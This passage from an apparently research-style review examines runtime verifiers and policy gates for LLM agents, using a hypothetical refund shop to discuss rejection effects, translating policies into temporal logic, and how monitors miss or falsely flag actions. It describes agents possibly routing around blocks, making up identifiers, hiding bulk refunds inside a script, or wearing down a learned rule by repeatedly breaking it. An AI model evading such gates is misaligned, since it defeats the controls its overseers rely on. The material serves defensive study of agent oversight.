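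| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 5.5% | 6.1% |

Across both verified architectures, runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with only a rejection succeeded 18.7% of the time. Rejections may have lowered the success rate by a few percentage points, but the agents would probably have failed most of these tasks anyway. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded only 7.7% of the time, though they may also have involved harder tasks.

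The absolute completion rates may not be very stable either. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of retail tasks in the main experiment but only 3.2% in a separate test of longer conversations, although both had a limit of 15 turns.

### Did blocked agents find other unsafe routes?

Dantas and colleagues call this study's finding the most consequential in their review. They write that safe success stayed low "because agents found other unsafe routes", and describe agents inventing new identifiers after each block. They also list "enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate) among the field's main claims.

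The study's data don't support either statement. Safe success didn't fall under Triad-Safety, and agents made up identifiers even without a verifier, as in the "John Doe" run. In the 28 runs with three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time, so the agent seems to have repeated its mistake instead of looking for a way around the rule. Fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn.

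An agent could still respond to a block by finding another unsafe route. Ray's experiment, in which some attacks succeeded only when a gate was in place, is weak evidence that this happens. To confirm it, we would need to compare what agents do after a block with what they do in the same situation without one. Sah and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

Dantas and colleagues do rate the certainty of the finding as very low, partly because no independent study has replicated the figures.

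### When enforcement raises success

Other systems have kept task success steady or raised it. Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by three to five percentage points for two commercial models, and ContrAgent left success on SOPBench almost unchanged.

*Reason Less, Verify More* reports the largest gain. It tested four small programs as gates on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current database before a change takes effect. One checks whether the fare, timing and insurance rules allow a cancellation, and another stops the agent from changing the number of passengers. If a gate rejects a call, the agent gets the reason and can continue.

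| Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with three times as many runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-4o-mini result is fairly solid. The repeat gave almost the same gain, and most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because nobody has repeated it, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

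These gains depend on how the benchmark scores violations. If the agent cancels a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the final database is wrong and the run fails. A gate that blocks the cancellation therefore can't turn a success into a failure, and the agent may pass simply by declining the request. Skipping an identity check doesn't change the final database, so the run counts as a success without a gate. With a gate, the agent has to go back, verify the customer and finish the job to succeed.

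So the same gate could appear to raise or lower success, depending on whether the benchmark already counts the violation as a failure. Safe success avoids this problem, but *Reason Less, Verify More* measures only final results. Its successful runs may therefore still include violations that the four gates don't cover.

### Why the results differ

Sah and colleagues' use of weak models may not explain their results. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4-9B started from almost the same success rate on airline tasks (29.6% and 28.7%, on two versions of the benchmark), but enforcement raised GPT-4o-mini's rate by 12 points and lowered GLM-4-9B's by 3. With Agent-C, the even smaller Qwen3-8B completed about 40% of τ-bench tasks without breaking Agent-C's rules. Those rules differ from the ones Sah and colleagues checked, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a small model can clearly complete some tasks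 safely.

The kind of checker probably matters more. In the best comparison, on SOPBench, the same agent completed 90% of permitted requests with ContrAgent but only 24% when a second language model checked its calls. Xiao and colleagues compiled contracts from SOPBench's own procedures and applied them to recorded runs. For 19 of 23 models, these contracts wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of safe runs.

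A language model can also err in the other direction and let violations through. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 computer tasks with hidden hazards. In one, the user asks the agent to delete her YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history, which the agent should leave alone. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could do the original version of every task. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, checked each proposed action and explained its objections. The run ended after three rejections in a row.

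| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 28 tasks | 28 tasks |
| Unsafe success | 17 tasks | 15 tasks |
| Stopped by the checker | – | 2 tasks |

The checker made one unsafe run safe, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had been safe without it. It left most unsafe runs unchanged, so poor recovery can't explain this result. It classified actions correctly about 80% of the time on the whole benchmark, but only 50% of the time on actions from these hazardous tasks.

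Fixed rules aren't always accurate, though. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, one gate was right in all 161 of its blocks and accounted for almost the entire gain, while another was right in only 5% of its blocks. Rules also cover only the hazards someone thought of in advance. A program can easily check that the rest of the browser history is still there, but only if its author anticipated that the agent might delete it.

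The wording of the rejection might also matter. ContrAgent's messages name the contract, explain the problem and, where possible, suggest the next step, such as checking the policy first. But the verifiers in the less successful studies gave reasons too, and agents don't always act on a good message. On SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent's success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the message. None of these studies varied only the message. AgentLTL's comparison of warnings with forced termination suggests that whether the agent may continue has a large effect.

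The domain matters partly because some domains' tools already enforce the rules. τ²-bench's retail tools reject forbidden cancellations, so the extra gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* added little there. The airline tools accept any well-formed call, as does the refund agent's `refund` tool, so the shop has more to gain from a gate than a company whose payment software already checks for approval.

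### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that were already old by late 2026. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests newer ones, but it uses coding tasks and a security policy that restricts what the agent can do on the computer, so it is not a replication of the τ-bench study. Under this policy, success fell by 2.4 points (Grok 4.5) to 13.5 points (Claude Sonnet 5) on a reduced set of tasks, and by 7.1 to 18.3 points on the full set.

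The full set includes seven tasks that no agent could complete without breaking the policy, so part of its larger drop in success rate was unavoidable. On other tasks, the benchmark's tests overstated the drop. In two of them, agents had built the required tool in a folder they were allowed to use, but the original test checked only the usual location. Correcting the tests raised the success rate on both tasks.

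The remaining drop is in total success. Without the policy, an agent could complete a task by a route that the policy forbids, and the benchmark would count it as a success. Part of the drop may therefore be unsafe successes that the policy was meant to remove, as with the approval gate in the example of 100 customers.

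## How is a contract written, and does it mean what its author meant?

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so a person or a language model has to translate each sentence into a formula. If the translation changes the meaning, the gate will enforce the wrong rule as reliably as it would have enforced the right one.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the shop's handbook contains this sentence:

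> The agent may refund an approved order, except while the order is under fraud review.

The translator first has to choose predicates. `refund(o)` and `granted(o)` can stay as they were. The fraud review is harder, because the agent doesn't open it and no tool call records it. To evaluate `review(o)`, the software around the agent has to look up the order's status in the shop's database at every call.

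In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements from software documents into LTL. Badly chosen predicates were among the most common mistakes. The models often packed several conditions into one predicate. They also tended to define separate predicates for opposites, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", instead of negating one. A monitor with separate predicates for "approved" and "not approved" could treat an order as both. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the model a fixed list of predicates.

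Next come scope and exceptions. The handbook leaves three things open, and only the shop can settle them:

- The sentence permits refunds of approved orders but doesn't forbid others. The shop means "only approved orders".
- If a review opens and closes after the approval, the old approval may or may not still count. Suppose the shop decides that it does.
- An approval could cover the order or just one amount. Suppose it covers the order.

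With these answers, the rule becomes (`O` again means "at this call or an earlier one"):

```
G ∀o. (refund(o) → (O granted(o) ∧ ¬review(o)))
```

Here is another translation, which is well formed and wrong:

```
G ∀o. ((O granted(o) ∧ ¬review(o)) → may_refund(o))
```

`may_refund(o)` means that the gate would allow a refund of order o. This version follows the handbook almost word for word. But an if-then formula is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If the order is under review, the left side is false, so the formula is true whatever the gate does. The formula therefore requires the gate to allow refunds that meet the conditions on the left side, but doesn't require it to block refunds that fail them.

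This is a real error with the names changed. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed a manual override except under two conditions. GPT-5 mini put both exceptions on the left side of the arrow, so its formula didn't forbid the override under either condition. Across the six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct.

The translator can check a formula by turning it back into English. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a system that controls machines such as vehicles. Fixed templates turn the formula into a sentence, and the system continues only after the user confirms it. Templates are a sensible choice because a language model might write a sentence that hides a mistake in the formula. But even with templates, the wrong formula above would become something like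 "always, if the supervisor has approved the order and it is not under review, the agent may refund it", which most people would accept because it is nearly what the handbook says. The paper leaves the effect of user confirmation to future work.

Tests on traces are harder to fool. In each of these runs, the gate lets every refund through:

| Run | Right verdict | Right formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
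| Approval, refund | accept | accept | accept |
| Refund without approval | reject | reject | accept |
| Approval, review opens, refund | reject | reject | accept |
| Approval, review opens and closes, refund | accept | accept | accept |

The last row records the shop's answer about old approvals. If the shop changes its mind and wants a fresh approval after every review, that verdict becomes "reject", and the rule becomes:

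```
G ∀o. (refund(o) → (¬review(o) S granted(o)))
```

This requires that no review has been open at any call since the approval. The monitor would still miss a review that opens and closes between two calls, because it reads the order's status only when the agent makes a call.

### How often models translate correctly

Newcomb and Ochoa had each model try each requirement five times, which gave 450 formulas, and judged them by hand. GPT 5.2 was right in 83% of its attempts and GPT-5 mini, the weakest, in 63%. Syntax was rarely the problem. The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), and in 23 cases the formula could be true in a run that broke the requirement.

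Longer requirements weren't always harder to write as formulas. Every attempt succeeded on a long requirement to keep retrying a failed setup until one of several things happened, which matches the "until" operator. Only 27% of attempts succeeded on a short requirement that let the person who started a call talk and everyone else only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. This is a problem for agent contracts, which are full of permissions, roles and exceptions. Even if each rule has an 83% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten rules right is only 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 16%, assuming the errors are independent.

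Asking several times doesn't solve this. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but also the least consistent, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways. Different models made the same mistake on the override requirement, so a majority vote would probably have chosen a wrong formula.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. Their main figure is that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Both percentages come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), and each is one model's score. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without examples. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model that Zuo and colleagues trained further on the task, scored 34.2%, the best result in the study. *Planetarium* also tested o1-mini and two smaller Gemma models.

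In this benchmark, a model reads a description of a small puzzle, such as stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms or painting floor tiles, and writes the starting position and the goal in the planning language PDDL. A program converts the model's answer and the reference answer into graphs and checks whether they match, so different ways of writing the same puzzle count as correct. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a puzzle that a planner could solve, but only about a quarter of the solvable ones matched the puzzle in the description.

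That gap between valid and correct is more useful than the percentages, which are a poor guide to contracts written in late 2026. The models are old, and many of their errors came from adding object types that the supplied puzzle definition didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The models were also describing a start and a goal, which is a different job from stating what an agent must never do.

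Newer results on temporal logic are better but still far from reliable. Bayat and colleagues generated random formulas and turned them into 5,900 English sentences. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula 69.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 66.8%. Some formulas had up to nine nested temporal operators, which makes them much more complicated than anything the shop needs. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Badly written English caused some of the original failures. Bayat and colleagues reviewed sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten points.

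Requirements from industry can leave their timing implicit. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o's ability to formalize 112 aerospace requirements, and it got 49 right. In one case, its formula required an output at the moment a mode began, though the requirement didn't. The same mistake in the shop would be `G(refund → email)`, which any agent that issues a refund would violate, because one call can't be both a refund and an email.

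These percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because the studies grade answers differently. Software can test whether two formulas are equivalent if they use the same predicates, but not if each model invents its own. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a language model to judge any answer that doesn't exactly match the reference, after comparing six possible judges with human experts. Any mistakes the judge makes affect the reported accuracy.

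### Experts, handbooks, past runs and single requests

A handbook is only one possible source of rules. Here is what four sources might give the shop:

| Source | Possible rule | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | No refund comes before approval. | The expert forgets about store credit. |
| The handbook | The customer shall be entitled to a refund. | The translation turns a right into a duty. |
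| Recorded runs | Look up each order only once. | A later run has a good reason to look twice. |
| The current request | This run may refund only order 17. | The customer also mentioned order 18. |

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, designed a language for experts who don't know formal logic. Every rule has the form "if this, then that", and every predicate comes with a description in plain English. Singapore's ban on chewing gum in the railway system becomes:

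```
InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)
```

A language model reads a text, finds the people in it and decides which predicates are true of them, and a program then applies the rules. Under the description of `ChewGum(x)`, for example, attempting to chew gum also counts. One researcher took three days to interpret the railway regulations and encode 31 of the 53. That is little time for rules that many applications can share, although the person who wrote them was a research scientist, not a railway official. The rule language has no temporal operators, so the shop would have to put "before" inside a predicate such as "the supervisor approved this order earlier".

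Kaewsawee and colleagues' system turned 79.2% of the rules it found in a university's policies into logical formulas. Most of the others failed because of their structure, such as long lists or embedded bullet points. The models also invented names that matched nothing in the organization's data. In a test on 15 data-protection rules, giving the models a list of allowed names raised the number of exact matches from 1 to 11.

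A formula can still omit part of the rule it represents. For example, the paper's formula for "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester" obliges every student to pay a fee but leaves out "before each semester", so a student who pays a year late satisfies it. The system also identified almost none of the permissions in leases. Leases often express a permission as "shall be entitled to", and the system had learned to associate "shall" with duties.

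Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, learn rules from recorded runs. One model (GPT-4.1) acts, and a second (o3-mini) reads the finished run and proposes constraints in LTL. After watching an agent in the game Minecraft craft the same tool twice, it might propose:

```
G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)
```

The second model bases its rules on error messages from the environment, wasteful steps, and situations where the existing rules left no possible action. It may write rules only about situations that occurred in the run. On 100 household tasks, the learned rules raised task completion by 25% over the same planner without them.

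These learned rules make the agent more efficient, while people still write the safety rules by hand. The difference matters because LogicGuard deletes a learned rule that keeps blocking the agent. That is reasonable for a rule about pickaxes, which may be wrong, but if the shop treated its approval rule this way, the agent could get rid of it by trying to break it often enough. Recorded runs also can't show why something never happened. If no past agent refunded a gift card, the shop may forbid such refunds, or no customer may have asked for one.

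A policy for a single task can be much narrower than a handbook. Conseca, like Progent, has a language model write a policy for each request. Conseca's model uses only trusted context, so instructions hidden in a customer's message can't shape the policy, and an ordinary program enforces the result. For the request "refund order 17", the policy can forbid refunds on every other order, which no permanent rule could do. But each request brings a new policy, and nobody has time to test each one on a set of traces. The permanent approval rule should therefore apply as well, whatever the task's policy allows.

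### What a proof about policy code leaves open

A model can also write the policy as program code. VeriGuard, a system from Google, generates such a policy, verifies it before the agent runs and then uses it as a monitor, as Dantas and colleagues describe. For the shop, the code and the property to prove might be:

```
def allow_refund(order, approved_orders):
    return order in approved_orders

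property: if allow_refund returns True,
          then order is in approved_orders
```

A proof covers every possible order and every set of approvals, not just the cases someone tested. If the model had written `return True` by mistake, the proof would have failed and the model could have tried again.

The proof shows that the code satisfies the property, but neither the code nor the property includes the fraud review. The verifier would therefore accept this function even though it breaks the handbook's rule. It would also accept `return False`, which never pays anyone, because the property restricts only the cases where the function returns `True`. To exclude that, the shop needs a second property requiring that an approved order pass if it isn't under review.

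The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct. If the surrounding software adds order 17 to `approved_orders` when the supervisor denies the request, the function still satisfies the property and the refund goes through. No proof about this function covers a refund that reaches the payment company by another route.

### Conflicts, dead rules and consistent mistakes

Some mistakes can be found without knowing what the author meant. Software can check whether a formula is one that no run satisfies, which blocks everything, or one that no run breaks, which has no effect.

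Conflicts between rules take more care. ContrAgent's check, for example, misses the one between the email rule and the ban on emails after reading card details. The shop can find it by adding the situation it cares about:

```
G(refund → F email)
G(card_read → G ¬email)
F(card_read ∧ F refund)
```

The third line requires a run in which the agent reads card details and later pays a refund. No run satisfies all three lines, so the solver reports the conflict before a customer encounters it. Someone still has to choose which situations to test. Testing every pair of triggers is feasible, since 20 rules have only 190 pairs, but some conflicts arise only when three triggers occur together.

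A rule can also be consistent and never apply. Suppose an engineer renames the `refund` tool to `issue_refund`. The predicate `refund` is now false of every call, so every trace satisfies the approval rule, including those with unapproved refunds. If instead the approval tool starts returning "Granted" with a capital letter, `granted` is never true and the gate blocks every refund. This mistake is less dangerous because customers complain the same day. To find rules that never apply, the shop can count how often each rule's condition was true in recent runs. A count of zero may be fine for a rule about emergencies, but the author should then write a trace in which the rule should apply and check that it does.

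None of these checks would catch the wrong formula about fraud reviews, because some runs satisfy it, others break it, and it conflicts with nothing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86.2% of its system's translations were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. So at least two thirds of the translations that passed those checks were wrong.

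Fixing a formula's syntax does less to fix its meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines a small model with software that enforces correct syntax and supplies relevant examples. With Mistral-7B, this raised the share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the correct meaning rose only from 7.1% to about 40%. A parser would have rejected most of the original bad translations, but more than half of the new translations were valid formulas with the wrong meaning, which only someone who knows the policy could catch.

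### When one call has many effects

Even a correct formula fails if its predicates are wrong about the run. Suppose the refund agent can use a command line and makes this call:

```
python pay_open_cases.py
```

When an agent runs a script, the trace contains one call, but the script may pay forty refunds. The predicate `refund` is false of that call, so the gate lets it through. The monitor could read the script first, but the script may download its instructions or take its list of orders from a file that changes. Even a short command such as `rm -r "$FOLDER"` can delete one temporary file or a year of records, depending on the variable's value. Hidden actions of this kind caused some of VIGIL's errors.

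The shop could instead have the payment system check every payment with the gate, whichever program requests it. For effects that no such system can intercept, giving the agent a few narrow tools and no command line is probably safer.

Someone also has to classify new tools, such as the one for store credit. The shop could refuse to connect a tool until someone has declared whether it moves money, sends messages or reads private data. An author who writes rules in those terms also has fewer names to get wrong, but a wrong declaration would affect every rule that uses it.

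Models that translate rules also have difficulty connecting words to a particular setting. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 68% of the time when Bayat and colleagues used placeholders such as `prop_1`, but only 48.37% of the time when they replaced these with instructions about colored regions on a robot's map. The two sets of formulas weren't identical, so the difference isn't entirely due to the wording.

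### Tests that miss meaning and judges that vary

Some policies use words for which no simple test exists. Suppose the shop forbids misleading emails, and the agent has refunded $30 of a $90 order. A program could test whether every amount in the email equals the amount refunded:

| Email | Misleading? | Amount test |
|---|---|---|
| "We have refunded $30." | no | passes |
| "We have refunded $90." | yes | fails |
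| "Your $30 is already in your account." (The bank needs three days.) | yes | passes |
| "We have refunded $30 but can't refund the other $60." | no | fails |

The test gives the same answer every time, and it is wrong about half of these emails. The shop could add more tests, but customers and agents will always find new ways to phrase things.

A language model can judge all four emails, but the verdicts depend on which model is used. Zhang and colleagues used RvLLM to find mistakes in solutions to school mathematics problems. Of 23 wrong solutions written by a small Qwen model, the same rules caught 12 when DeepSeek-V3 decided which predicates were true, but only 5 when Qwen 2.5 32B did.

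Judged predicates also raise false alarms. On the railway regulations, Gemini 2.0 Flash alone detected 37.0% of the violations. Adding RvLLM raised detection to 87.2%, but the share of harmless scenarios correctly cleared fell from 100% to 82.6%. The scoring partly explains both changes. It counts a violation if either the model or RvLLM reports one, so adding RvLLM could never lower detection or reduce false alarms. The 82.6% is also based on only about two dozen harmless scenarios. Still, even a small error rate adds up over a long run. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable emails, an agent that sends 20 of them has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors.

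"Necessary" is even harder to check, because it depends on what information the agent had at the time. Suppose the shop lets the agent read a customer's order history only when necessary. A judge that has seen the history has more information than the agent had when it made the call to read it, so the judge should get only the trace up to that call. The shop could also replace "necessary" with a testable condition, such as "only if the customer mentions another order". That rule is stricter in some cases and looser in others, so the shop should approve it as a new policy, not treat it as a translation of the old one.

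The choice can differ from predicate to predicate. The shop can check "the supervisor has approved this order" against a record, so it has no reason to use a model. A model is probably better for judging "this email is misleading", and a wrong verdict does little harm if it only sends the email to a person for review. RvLLM also lets a predicate be "unknown" when the text doesn't settle it, and the shop can decide in advance how to handle that. It should block the refund if the approval is unknown, but it could let the email go if only the tone is unknown.

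If the trace records each verdict and the version of the model that gave it, anyone who replays the run gets the same result from the formula. The replay also repeats any wrong verdicts, so the shop still has to compare a sample of them with the judgment of its own staff.
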